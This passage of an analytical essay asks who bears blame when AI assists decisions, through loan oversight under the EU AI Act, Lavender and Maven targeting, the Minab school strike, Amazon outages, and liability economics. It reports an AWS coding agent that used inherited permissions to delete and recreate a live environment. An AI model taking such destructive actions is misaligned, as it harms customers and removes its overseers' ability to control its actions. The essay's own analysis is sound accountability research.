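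The AI Act could also make it harder to blame the employee who oversees the software. It places its duties on the provider and the deployer, unlike the American aviation rule that makes the pilot in command directly responsible. A bank that assigns oversight to an untrained employee with no power to overrule the software breaks the law itself and can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Investigators would therefore have to ask what training and authority the bank gave her. The oversight duty would not settle who compensates an applicant for a loss. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation when a company harms them by violating the regulation, whereas the EU Product Liability Directive covers harm such as injury and damaged property, not a refused loan.

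This defence is persuasive only if someone enforces the duty and checks more than paperwork. For credit scoring, the provider normally assesses its own compliance. It must document the oversight measures, but the Act does not expressly require a trial showing that real employees, working at their normal pace, notice when the system is wrong. Green's burden of proof would require such a trial. Without one, a bank could meet the requirements on paper by training its loan officers and giving them an override button they never have time to use.

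## Military approval of targets proposed by software

An officer who approves targets proposed by software does much the same job as a loan officer who signs off on scores, but a mistake can kill people and the records are usually secret. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly approved people as bombing targets after about 20 seconds of review. In Iran, American missiles hit a girls' school that was still listed as a military site. The people who approved these targets may have had little effective control, but so far they have not become obvious moral crumple zones. Most of the public blame has gone to the software, the armed forces and political leaders.

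### What is known about Lavender

Most claims about Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, come from Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, a nonprofit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. The investigation relied on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence, according to The Conversation. The sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers reportedly had sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not have to check why it had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

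Later accounts have made the 20-second claim broader and more certain. In the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, one source says officers were often just a "rubber stamp" and reports personally spending about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man. In a follow-up, +972 Magazine attributed the figure to "intelligence officers", and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, includes it among "documented cases". The source may well have described a common practice, but the original passage gives one anonymous person's account of their own habit.

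The sources also reportedly put Lavender's error rate at 10%. A mistaken target might share a name with a Hamas member or have inherited a militant's phone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The Israeli military replied that the software's data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions.

That reply does not contradict the claim about 20 seconds, because an officer who glances at a file and approves it has formally made the decision. +972 Magazine agrees that Israel was not using fully autonomous weapons, so both sides accept that software supplied information and a person approved the strike. They disagree about how much the approval involved. The figures of 37,000 people, 20 seconds and 10% remain reported claims.

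### What an approver has time to check

The average time available for each target is the number of reviewers multiplied by their working hours, divided by the number of targets. If software multiplies the targets and the army does not add reviewers, each check has to get shorter. Taking the reported figures at face value gives a sense of the scale:

| Time per target | Targets per reviewer per hour | Mistaken targets among them | Hours needed for 37,000 targets |
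|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 180 | 18 | 206 |
| 10 minutes | 6 | 0.6 | 6,167 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 0.1 | 37,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the army may not have considered striking everyone Lavender marked. Reviewing each target for ten minutes instead of 20 seconds would still take thirty times as much staff time.

More time helps only if the officer can use it to find mistakes. Confirming that a target is male would reveal the mistake if the software had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a man with the same name as a militant. An officer who never opened the raw intelligence might miss the second mistake even with an hour to review the target.

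If the sources are right, these officers had the authority to reject a target, but not the time or information to know when they should. Their responsibility was still more than nominal, because they reportedly knew that Lavender made mistakes and approved its targets anyway, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island did not know that their gauge was misleading. Someone who approves 180 targets an hour and believes that one in ten is wrong can foresee approving wrong targets, even without knowing which they are.

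A defender of Lavender could fairly reply that human analysts also misidentify people. To judge whether the software made targeting worse, we would need to know the analysts' error rate on similar cases and the effect of the much larger number of targets.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, according to a Bloomberg investigation reported in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. After the first strike, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called their parents to collect them. The second missile hit the prayer room (MacCleery, 2026, *There Are No Machines of Loving Grace Without People*). The death toll is still uncertain. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while Bloomberg counted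 123 children, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

The building had once belonged to the Iranian naval base next door. A wall had separated the two since 2016, and commercial satellite images showed the school, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency still classified the building as a military target. According to a preliminary military finding, which the New York Times reported and Futurism relayed, officers at Central Command created the coordinates from the agency's outdated data.

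An intelligence analyst reportedly flagged the change in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Three sources also told CNN about repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and senior officials apparently ignored those warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

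Much less is known about the role of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American forces were using Maven, a battlefield intelligence platform from Palantir that runs partly on Anthropic's AI model Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said humans made the decisions. According to Bloomberg's sources, Pentagon investigators found that some of his staff had relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting problems in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

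This does not show that AI chose the school. The Pentagon has not explained whether Maven proposed the target, ranked it or only displayed it, or whether Claude processed any information about it. It also has not said who approved the strike or what that person could see. "Over-reliance" might mean only that people expected the software to catch a mistake that others had left in a database.

Time may also have been short. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise the list. Spending one hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 eight-hour shifts. But military planners can prepare targets long before a war, so we can't infer how long anyone spent on the school. With an extra hour, they might still have missed the analyst's warning, which was in another system,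 but checking a recent satellite image could have been enough to catch the mistake.

### Who got the blame

President Trump first suggested that Iran had hit the school, according to The New York Times (2026). Critics of military AI soon blamed the software. Albergotti (2026) then reported, in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, pointing to old data that people had entered into Maven. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that the strike looked like a targeting failure, not an AI malfunction, though he had no inside knowledge.

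*AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026), a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer, argued that the debate about AI obscured American responsibility. MacCleery blamed the removal of safeguards. A Pentagon programme to reduce civilian harm had kept no-strike lists and helped verify targets, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it by 90%. Its staff at Central Command reportedly fell from more than ten to one, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026).

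*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026), a paper on AI and art, calls Minab the hardest test of the argument that humans are to blame, because AI targeting can "compress judgment to near zero". There is no public evidence of how much judgement anyone exercised over this target, though the claim could be true of AI targeting in general. Blaming "humans" is also too broad, because the analyst who flagged the change, the officers who used the old data and the leaders who cut the staff do not deserve equal blame.

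The official inquiries have not settled this. An initial American inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible for the school strike in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, officials said that the full investigation had been nearly complete for months, but that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). In late November, after the elections, there was still no official explanation of the cause (72news.ru, 2026, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии*, citing The Atlantic).

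A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that American forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site but failed to verify it properly. The mission considered this reckless, not just negligent, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk that the building was civilian. It also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

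The mission's account of the intelligence differs from the American one, which is mainly about the building's old classification. Both could be true, but a false report about a commander and an outdated database entry would be different mistakes, and different people might be responsible for each.

Representative Thomas Massie's resolution to impeach Hegseth blames him for dismantling the safeguards. That places the blame near the top of the chain of command, while the public does not know which officer approved the target. Secrecy may keep that officer from becoming a moral crumple zone, but it also protects everyone else involved.

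### Agency laundering

In 2019, the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham described agency laundering, in which a technical process protects the person who chose to use it. This is the reverse of a moral crumple zone, where a person protects the machine. Someone responsible for an outcome gives the process a part in producing it and treats the process as, say, neutral or reliable. This obscures their own responsibility, and they avoid accounting properly for what happened. A manager does this if she chooses a program to rank her staff, dismisses the people at the bottom and tells them that the program made the decision.

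*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) catalogues how organisations respond to criticism of their AI systems, including by shifting responsibility to others and by blaming human operators. For example, Detroit's police chief attributed a wrongful arrest to poor investigative work. Palantir's statement about the data in Maven also shifts responsibility, which may be fair, depending partly on what Palantir had told the military that Maven could catch.

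The public evidence for agency laundering at Minab is weak. Critics blamed the software more than the government did, and Cooper had insisted that humans made the decisions. The administration has mostly avoided giving an explanation. Israel's public position on Lavender was also that people decided, although one officer told the Guardian that the machine "made it easier" to carry out many strikes. The officer may have found the machine's involvement comforting without using it to avoid accountability.

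A delay between approval and attack can also help a commander avoid answering for the attack. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that a commander who authorises an autonomous weapon can later deny knowing specifically what it did. Having commanders accept responsibility in advance would partly solve this, but the paper points out that tracing responsibility to the authorisation does not ensure that a legislature or the public ever sees the record.

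To tell the two patterns apart at Minab, investigators would need records of what the approver saw, how long they spent on the target and whether they could have rejected it. If the approver had no realistic way to discover the school and the Pentagon mainly punished that person, the case would be a moral crumple zone. To identify laundering, investigators would need to know what leaders had claimed about Maven's reliability, which warnings they had received before the strike and whether they cited the software when asked to justify their own decisions.

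The reported finding of "over-reliance on AI" could support either pattern. It is a criticism of the people who trusted the software, although it sounds like a criticism of the software itself. If the final report goes no further, those people could be blamed for decisions about staffing and speed that others made. If officials shorten the finding to "AI error", they could blame the software and obscure the same decisions.

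The strike has led to some changes. Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, according to Bloomberg's source. Draft defence bills from both chambers of Congress would force the Pentagon to hand over the report. But members of the House were still complaining in October about the cuts to civilian-harm staff, so one of the main human checks had apparently not recovered.

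### Operators who blame themselves

An approver who escapes public blame may still suffer moral injury, the lasting distress of having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs. Devitt (2022) argues that military AI puts operators at risk of it, because they can feel responsible for harm that a much larger system produced. She also warns that they may become moral crumple zones.

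Militaries tend to blame atrocities on "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose organisation has put them in a position where they cannot act on their own judgement, for instance because layers of software push them to comply with its assessment. Devitt draws on the scholar Neta Crawford, who argues that militaries treat some civilian deaths as accidents when they result from rules, procedures and training.

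Devitt's conditions for moral blame are close to the working test. She adds that being misinformed is an excuse, unless the person's own actions kept them from finding out. An officer who had no way to see the 2019 warning about the school would have a good excuse, but one who ignored an instruction to check old data would not.

The excuse may not relieve the officer's guilt. Devitt warns that some operators may become detached from their work, while others may feel too responsible for it. She suggests interviewing operators about how responsible they felt for particular decisions, and assessing AI systems for psychological risks as employers assess other workplace hazards. These proposals don't show how many operators suffer moral injury, and the condition of the officers involved at Minab is unknown. Withholding the investigation could make it harder for anyone who approved the strike in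 good faith to learn from it, as doctors often learn from serious errors.

### Schwarz on responsibility and military AI

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, acknowledges the large literature on the responsibility gap but thinks attention has drifted towards making systems comply with the law. An attack can be lawful and still unethical. She also worries that a flexible phrase like "responsible AI" can empty responsibility of its moral meaning.

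For Schwarz, responsibility is a relationship between people. Whoever uses force must be able to answer to those it affects, and must treat them as humans rather than as data points. A machine cannot do this, so humans remain responsible in war however much of the work software does. She wants us to ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, not only how to make weapons legally compliant.

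Her question is useful for assessing Lavender, because a lower error rate would not settle whether an army should approve targets so quickly. It is less useful for deciding how much blame one officer deserves for one strike, which requires evidence about what the officer knew and could have done. The Pentagon has not released that evidence for Minab.

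## Employees who answer for the work of AI agents

The software that Israeli officers reportedly used in Gaza produced lists of people for them to approve. An AI agent can do the work itself, for example by changing the code that runs a website. A company may have a person approve each change, or may look for someone responsible only after the agent has done damage. When an agent caused an outage at Amazon in December 2025, the company blamed "user error", although an employee said that engineers had let the agent work without intervening. Closer checking might not have helped much, because in recent experiments people who consulted a chatbot accepted its wrong answers about four times out of five.

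### The outage that Amazon called user error

During the December outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, customers in part of mainland China could not use a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon also sells to other companies, make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

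The newspaper had first reported the story in February 2026, and Amazon publicly disputed it. The company said the cause was "misconfigured access controls", not AI. Someone had set up a role, which determines what a user or program may do, with the wrong permissions. Amazon argued that this could have happened with any developer tool, or with a person typing commands. It also said that the outage had affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it.

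A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The employee described at least two outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

Kiro normally needs approval from two people before it deploys changes, but this time it had inherited its operator's wider permissions, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026). PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that Kiro "puts developers in control" and reports that, according to the spokesperson, it asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Even by the company's description, the protection depended on how somebody had configured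 the tool.

Amazon is right that overly broad permissions are dangerous whoever holds them. But the permissions only explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, not why it treated deletion as a sensible way to finish the job. An experienced engineer with the same access might well have hesitated. Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer its explanation, since it wants other companies to trust Kiro with their systems.

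"User error" also leaves unclear which user was at fault. The engineer who started Kiro may not have set up the role, and may not have known that the agent would inherit its permissions. An engineer who did know had effective control before the agent started, because restricting its access would have prevented the deletion. Once the agent was running, an engineer who was not watching it had very little control. In most of the earlier cases, the person's best chance to prevent the harm came while the machine was running.

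Calling this engineer a moral crumple zone would be a stretch, because Amazon's statement named no one. But the company did protect its product by pointing to a human, much as Elish describes. It had also been pushing staff to use such tools. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and closely tracked whether they did.

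Amazon blamed the user, but it also introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Decoder notes that this review was not mandatory before the incidents. If a second engineer now has to approve the access itself, her job is fairly manageable, because she can consider before anything goes wrong whether an agent should be able to delete a live system at all.

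### The disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see their account details. The outage was one of four serious incidents in a single week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

A briefing note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed, among the contributing factors, new uses of generative AI for which the company had not yet fully established safeguards. The note also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed approval from more senior engineers for any AI-assisted changes, according to the Financial Times. Someone deleted a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" before the meeting, Roytburg writes, citing the newspaper, which had seen both versions.

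Amazon later published a second rebuttal, which *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates to about three weeks after the first. Amazon said that none of the incidents had involved code written by AI and that only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI.

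The sign-off rule is disputed. The newspaper's wording does not make clear whether the rule was new, so both accounts could be accurate if the note was a reminder to engineers of an existing practice. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site. That suggests some extra scrutiny, but it does not show that every AI-assisted change needs a senior engineer's sign-off.

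Amazon said, a little strangely, that the cause of the wiki incident was "unrelated to AI", even though the engineer had acted on an AI tool's bad advice. More usefully, it admitted that its systems let one team's mistake have a "broader impact than it should have". Correcting that design fault would limit the damage from the next mistake, whether a person or an agent made it.

### What a senior engineer could catch

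If the rule works as the newspaper reported, a senior engineer has the authority to reject a change and probably the skill to judge it, which is more than many overseers in the earlier cases had. She is more likely to lack information, because she can see the proposed change but may not see which documents the AI tool relied on. In the wiki incident, she could have caught the mistake if she happened to know the page was out of date, or if the change looked wrong for some other reason.

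She also needs to know that AI was involved. An engineer who asks a tool for advice and then makes the change himself may not think of it as AI-assisted, so the rule depends partly on junior staff reporting how they reached their conclusions. Requiring review of all risky changes, whatever tool the engineer used, would avoid this problem.

Time is harder to provide. For example, if eight engineers each submit five changes a day and she spends ten minutes on each change, reviewing takes her six hours and forty minutes. AI tools are meant to help engineers produce more changes, but her day does not get longer. Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day. Amazon denies that the cuts caused the increase in outages.

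Roytburg cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by the company ActivTrak, which found that time spent on email and messaging more than doubled after workers adopted AI tools, while time for focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9%. The comparison can't prove that AI caused these changes, but the loss of uninterrupted time is a concern because careful review depends on it.

So the same signature could reflect effective control on a quiet day and nominal responsibility on a busy one.

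### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

Employees can also have to answer for AI decisions they had no power to approve or reject. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers about the AI systems they used: six doctors, five bank employees, and five people whose work involved AI for scheduling, hiring or allocating resources. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where participants demonstrated how they used the system.

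The researchers found that AI played three roles:

| Role of the AI | Who used it | Who made the decision | What the worker had to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Doctors | The doctor | Their own decision |
| Arbiter | Bank staff | The AI system | Explaining the AI's decision to customers |
| Manager | Staff in scheduling, hiring and planning | Usually the AI, by default | Any departure from what the AI recommended |

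The bank employees are closest to Elish's idea. Automated underwriting software approved or denied loans, and the employees had to tell customers the decision. One banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Lee and colleagues call a worker in this position an "explainer-of-record".

The bankers often had nothing useful to say. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and the officer could only apologise. Two branch managers mentioned customers whose bankruptcies had followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. The managers thought the software had missed this context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result.

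These employees lacked both the information and the authority that the working test requires. The consequences they described were mostly awkward conversations with disappointed customers, which are much milder than what Vasquez or a doctor facing a lawsuit went through. But their banks expected them to explain refusals without giving them the information to do so. The employees wanted to know what had caused a refusal and what the customer could change, which is roughly what the Court of Justice says applicants are entitled to know.

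In the manager role, workers usually had some freedom to disagree with the AI, but using it could cause trouble for them and their coworkers. A recruiting director said that his team normally followed the AI's recommendation, and that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". At a chain where AI assigned workers to their stations, someone came in to check that staff were following the system. A supply chain analyst complained that one person departing from the plan could disrupt everyone else's work.

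Lee and colleagues call the common problem "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that workers stay accountable for outcomes after authority over those outcomes has shifted to the AI. They want organisations to ask, before introducing a system, where it will sit in the chain of decisions, who will have to answer for its output, and what that person will need. Bank staff would need explanations they can pass on to customers and a proper way to correct a case the software got wrong.

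The study shows that such jobs exist, but not how common they are. The explainer-of-record role is based on only five people, all of whom used automated underwriting. Each role matched one field almost exactly, so the differences between roles may have more to do with banking or medicine than with what the AI does. The researchers did not interview customers or the managers who had chosen the systems. They published another part of the same sessions in 2024, so the interviews predate the recent spread of AI agents. Most of the systems produced decisions, recommendations or schedules rather than carrying out long tasks by themselves, as Kiro can.

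### Why people accept wrong answers they could reject

Giving these workers more authority would help only if they used it well. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people reject wrong answers from AI when they are free to do so. Their three main experiments used short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

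In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. A third worked alone, and the rest could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. Participants could always enter a different answer from the chatbot's.

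People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of puzzles on which people never opened the chat. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident than those working alone (77% against 65% on average), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

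Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that someone adopts an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition or reasoning. They consider it broader than automation bias because the person supposedly stops deliberating altogether. Their main measure can't quite show that, because it counts anyone who consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer, including people who thought hard and found the explanation convincing. And since people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong, some of those who "surrendered" would probably have made the same mistake without help. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the chatbot misled people, because the researchers randomly assigned both the chatbot and its errors.

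On the same figures, if people kept behaving the same way, access to the chatbot would improve their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. A company could therefore reasonably give its staff a fallible AI tool because it improves their work overall. But staff do worst when the tool is wrong, so the company could not reasonably count them as an independent check on it.

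A second experiment, with 485 people, gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on puzzles the chatbot got wrong was 20.4% without a time limit and 12.1% with one.

The third experiment is the most relevant to employers because it tested whether people check more carefully when they have a reason to. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, but still accepted most of the wrong answers. The table shows a less encouraging comparison.

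| Percentage of puzzles answered correctly | No AI | Accurate AI | Faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, without pay and feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, with pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

Pay and feedback improved everyone's performance, including when they worked without AI. But people who received both still scored almost 19 points lower with a faulty chatbot than with none, so there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the damage from bad advice. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the feedback. Few reviewers get feedback this fast, and a senior engineer may learn about a bad change weeks later.

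These percentages may not apply to professionals. The participants had no special expertise in the puzzles, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, and its mistakes were ones that people find naturally tempting. Experts also know things about their work that the AI does not, which helped the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County resist incorrect scores. The researchers also did not test personal accountability, so their results don't show what would have happened if participants had been required to sign and defend their answers.

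### Whether every decision needs a named person

Managers often hear that each AI decision should have a clear human owner. TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, an article about a governance panel at the MIT Sloan CIO Symposium, lists "clear decision ownership" among the things companies using AI agents need. The advice is appealing because it directly addresses the problem of many hands. If nobody is in charge of an agent, everyone can assume somebody else is watching it, and customers have nobody to complain to.

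An agent may cause harm that can't be traced to any single decision. The consultancy BCG (2025) gives the example of factory agents that pursue conflicting goals and together cause production delays. The owner of each agent could check it and find nothing wrong. Someone would have to govern the whole system and have the power to change how the agents work together, but that person couldn't also review everything each agent does.

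Companies will face this choice more often if their plans hold. In a survey by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, 10% of companies let AI agents make decisions, and companies expected that share to rise to 35% within three years. Of the executives surveyed, 69% agreed that agents require fundamentally new approaches to management. BCG sells management advice, so it has an interest in that answer, though the executives may still be right.

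The wiki incident at Amazon shows why it matters what a named person is responsible for. If Amazon had named an owner for the decision, it would presumably have been the engineer who followed the bad advice. But other people could have prevented the outage more reliably, by updating the wiki, making the tool show the age of its sources, or limiting how far one mistake could spread. Naming an owner for each of those tasks would give responsibility to people who could help prevent such outages. Naming only the engineer would be simpler, but it would come close to choosing a moral crumple zone in advance.

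Someone senior would still have to answer for the combination, including how many changes the company expects its staff to review. The two approaches are compatible if the people named as responsible include those at every level up to the top of the company. In practice, a company may find it easier to add a junior employee's signature, which costs little and does not require anyone to slow down.

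### When no person approves each step

When no employee approves an agent's actions, nobody can accuse an employee of missing the error on the screen. Blame has to go elsewhere, and recent incidents differ in where it went. Amazon blamed a user and access controls after Kiro deleted the environment. In 2026 OpenAI answered for its agent's access to a Medicare portal at an Australian parliamentary hearing, while Meta blamed a testing partner's misconfiguration.

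OpenAI's case is the least like a moral crumple zone, because the developer had to explain what its own agent had done. Appearing before a parliament fulfils a duty to explain, but it does not make a company compensate anyone for harm, and the people questioning the company may have no power to punish it.

Amazon and Meta both blamed a configuration. That may be fair, since whoever sets an agent's permissions often has more control than an employee who approves its hundredth change of the day. The person setting permissions can take their time and refuse access that the agent does not need, but they may not know what the agent will do with the access it gets. An engineer who lets an agent edit a system may not expect it to delete the system and start again, particularly if the agent's developer has not warned of this.

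Removing the approver could therefore only move the moral crumple zone to an earlier stage. The blame would fall on whoever set up the agent, possibly someone at a smaller company with less influence over the public account. Three incidents are too few to establish this, and companies with reputations to protect supplied much of the explanation. To judge whether "misconfiguration" is a fair verdict, an investigator would need to know who granted the permissions, what the developer had told that person about the agent, and whether a safer setting would have let them do their job.

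## Whether holding the human liable makes the system safer

Organisations often name a person to answer for an AI system because they expect that person to be more careful. That expectation is reasonable, but care helps only if the person can reduce the risk. If a developer could remove most of the danger by changing the product, holding the operator liable may leave most of it in place. We also have a moral duty to give victims an answer, but that is a better reason to name a senior person than the nearest employee. Two recent laws put less of the burden on the operator. A British law gives people immunity from prosecution for how an authorised self-driving car drives, and an EU law makes it easier to sue software makers.

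### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should mainly try to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. On this view, preventing every accident would be a mistake, because some precautions cost more than the harm they prevent. He argued that the law should make the "cheapest cost avoider" responsible. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) similarly recommends putting the cost of accidents on whoever "can most cheaply avoid them".

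In an invented example, a doctor in private practice uses an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing a patient $1 million of harm, an average of $10,000 a year. The doctor could reduce the chance to 0.9% by checking the system's output more carefully, which would cost $500 in time and effort. The developer could reduce it to 0.2% by redesigning the system for $3,000 a year.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Chance of harm | Average harm | Total cost |
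|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Doctor takes care | $500 | 0.9% | $9,000 | $9,500 |
| Developer redesigns | $3,000 | 0.2% | $2,000 | $5,000 |

The redesign costs six times as much as the doctor's care, but the developer is still the cheapest cost avoider because the redesign leads to the lowest total cost.

Suppose the law makes one party pay for any harm, regardless of fault (strict liability), and each party considers only its own costs.

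| Who is liable | What the doctor does | What the developer does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the doctor, who can pay in full | Takes care, because $500 of effort saves $1,000 | Nothing, because a redesign would cost $3,000 and save it nothing | $9,500 |
| Only the developer | Nothing, because care would save the doctor nothing | Redesigns, because $3,000 saves $8,000 | $5,000 |
| Only the doctor, who owns just $20,000 | Nothing, because $500 of effort would save $20 | Nothing | $10,000 |

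Making the doctor liable makes the system slightly safer, as people who believe in naming a responsible person expect, but making the developer liable reduces the total cost by ten times as much.

If the numbers were different, the doctor would be the right person to hold liable. But investigators can easily overestimate what an operator can do, because they look back at a single moment. Looking up from a phone for one second takes a driver almost no effort, but to be sure of looking up at the right second, the driver has to stay alert through years of uneventful journeys, which is much harder.

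### Operators who cannot pay

In the last row of the table, the doctor is liable for a million dollars but can lose only $20,000. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation, in which someone cannot pay fully for the harm they cause. In his example, a person with $30,000 treats liability of $100,000 exactly like liability of $30,000. People in this position tend to take too little care. They may also take up risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

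The problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they were careless. Under strict liability, the doctor in the example would need more than $500,000 in assets for taking care to be worthwhile, because care only reduces the chance of paying. Under a negligence rule, taking care removes the liability, so $50,000 would be enough. With only $20,000, the doctor would not take care under either rule.

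Few loan officers or safety drivers could pay a million dollars in damages. Their employer often has to pay instead, through vicarious liability, though the plaintiff still has to begin by blaming the employee who signed. Shavell expects vicarious liability to reduce risk if the employer has assets of its own at stake and can control what the employee does. Besides supervising its staff, a hospital or bank can usually give them more time or buy better software.

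Liability insurance would also ensure that victims receive some money, but its effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve incentives to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful people are, and weakens those incentives when they cannot. An insurer can easily check whether a car has a driver-monitoring camera or whether a hospital has its radiologists read each scan twice, but it would struggle to check whether a radiologist was concentrating. If the doctor in the example had full insurance at a fixed price, she would have no financial reason to spend $500 on care.

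Fear of prison can influence someone who has no money to lose. Shavell mentions criminal punishment as one remedy, though an expensive one for society. Prosecutors used it against Rafaela Vasquez and Kevin Aziz Riad, neither of whom could have paid the damages for a death. But even a perfectly effective threat would only make operators take the precautions available to them. In the example, it would reduce the total cost from $10,000 to $9,500 but would not bring about the redesign.

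Developers can be judgment-proof too. The redesign in the example would be worthwhile only for a developer with more than $375,000 to lose, so a start-up with less might risk bankruptcy instead. Making developers liable therefore works best if they are large or insured, or if the law requires them to prove that they can pay. Shavell points out that a minimum-assets rule could shut a small company out of the market because it could not pay for its worst possible accident, even if it could pay the average cost of its accidents.

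### Whether buyers can bargain for safety

A defender of operator liability could reply that it does not matter whom the law makes liable, because the parties can make a deal. Suppose again that the doctor is liable and can pay in full. The developer offers the redesigned system, which is safer for the patient, for an extra $5,000 a year. The doctor's average costs, including the higher price, fall from $9,500 to $7,000, and the developer makes an extra $2,000 after paying for the redesign, so both are better off.

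This applies a well-known argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Calabresi and Melamed accept the logic but emphasise how much it assumes, namely that the parties have perfect knowledge and can negotiate without obstacles. They add that nobody assumes this in practice.

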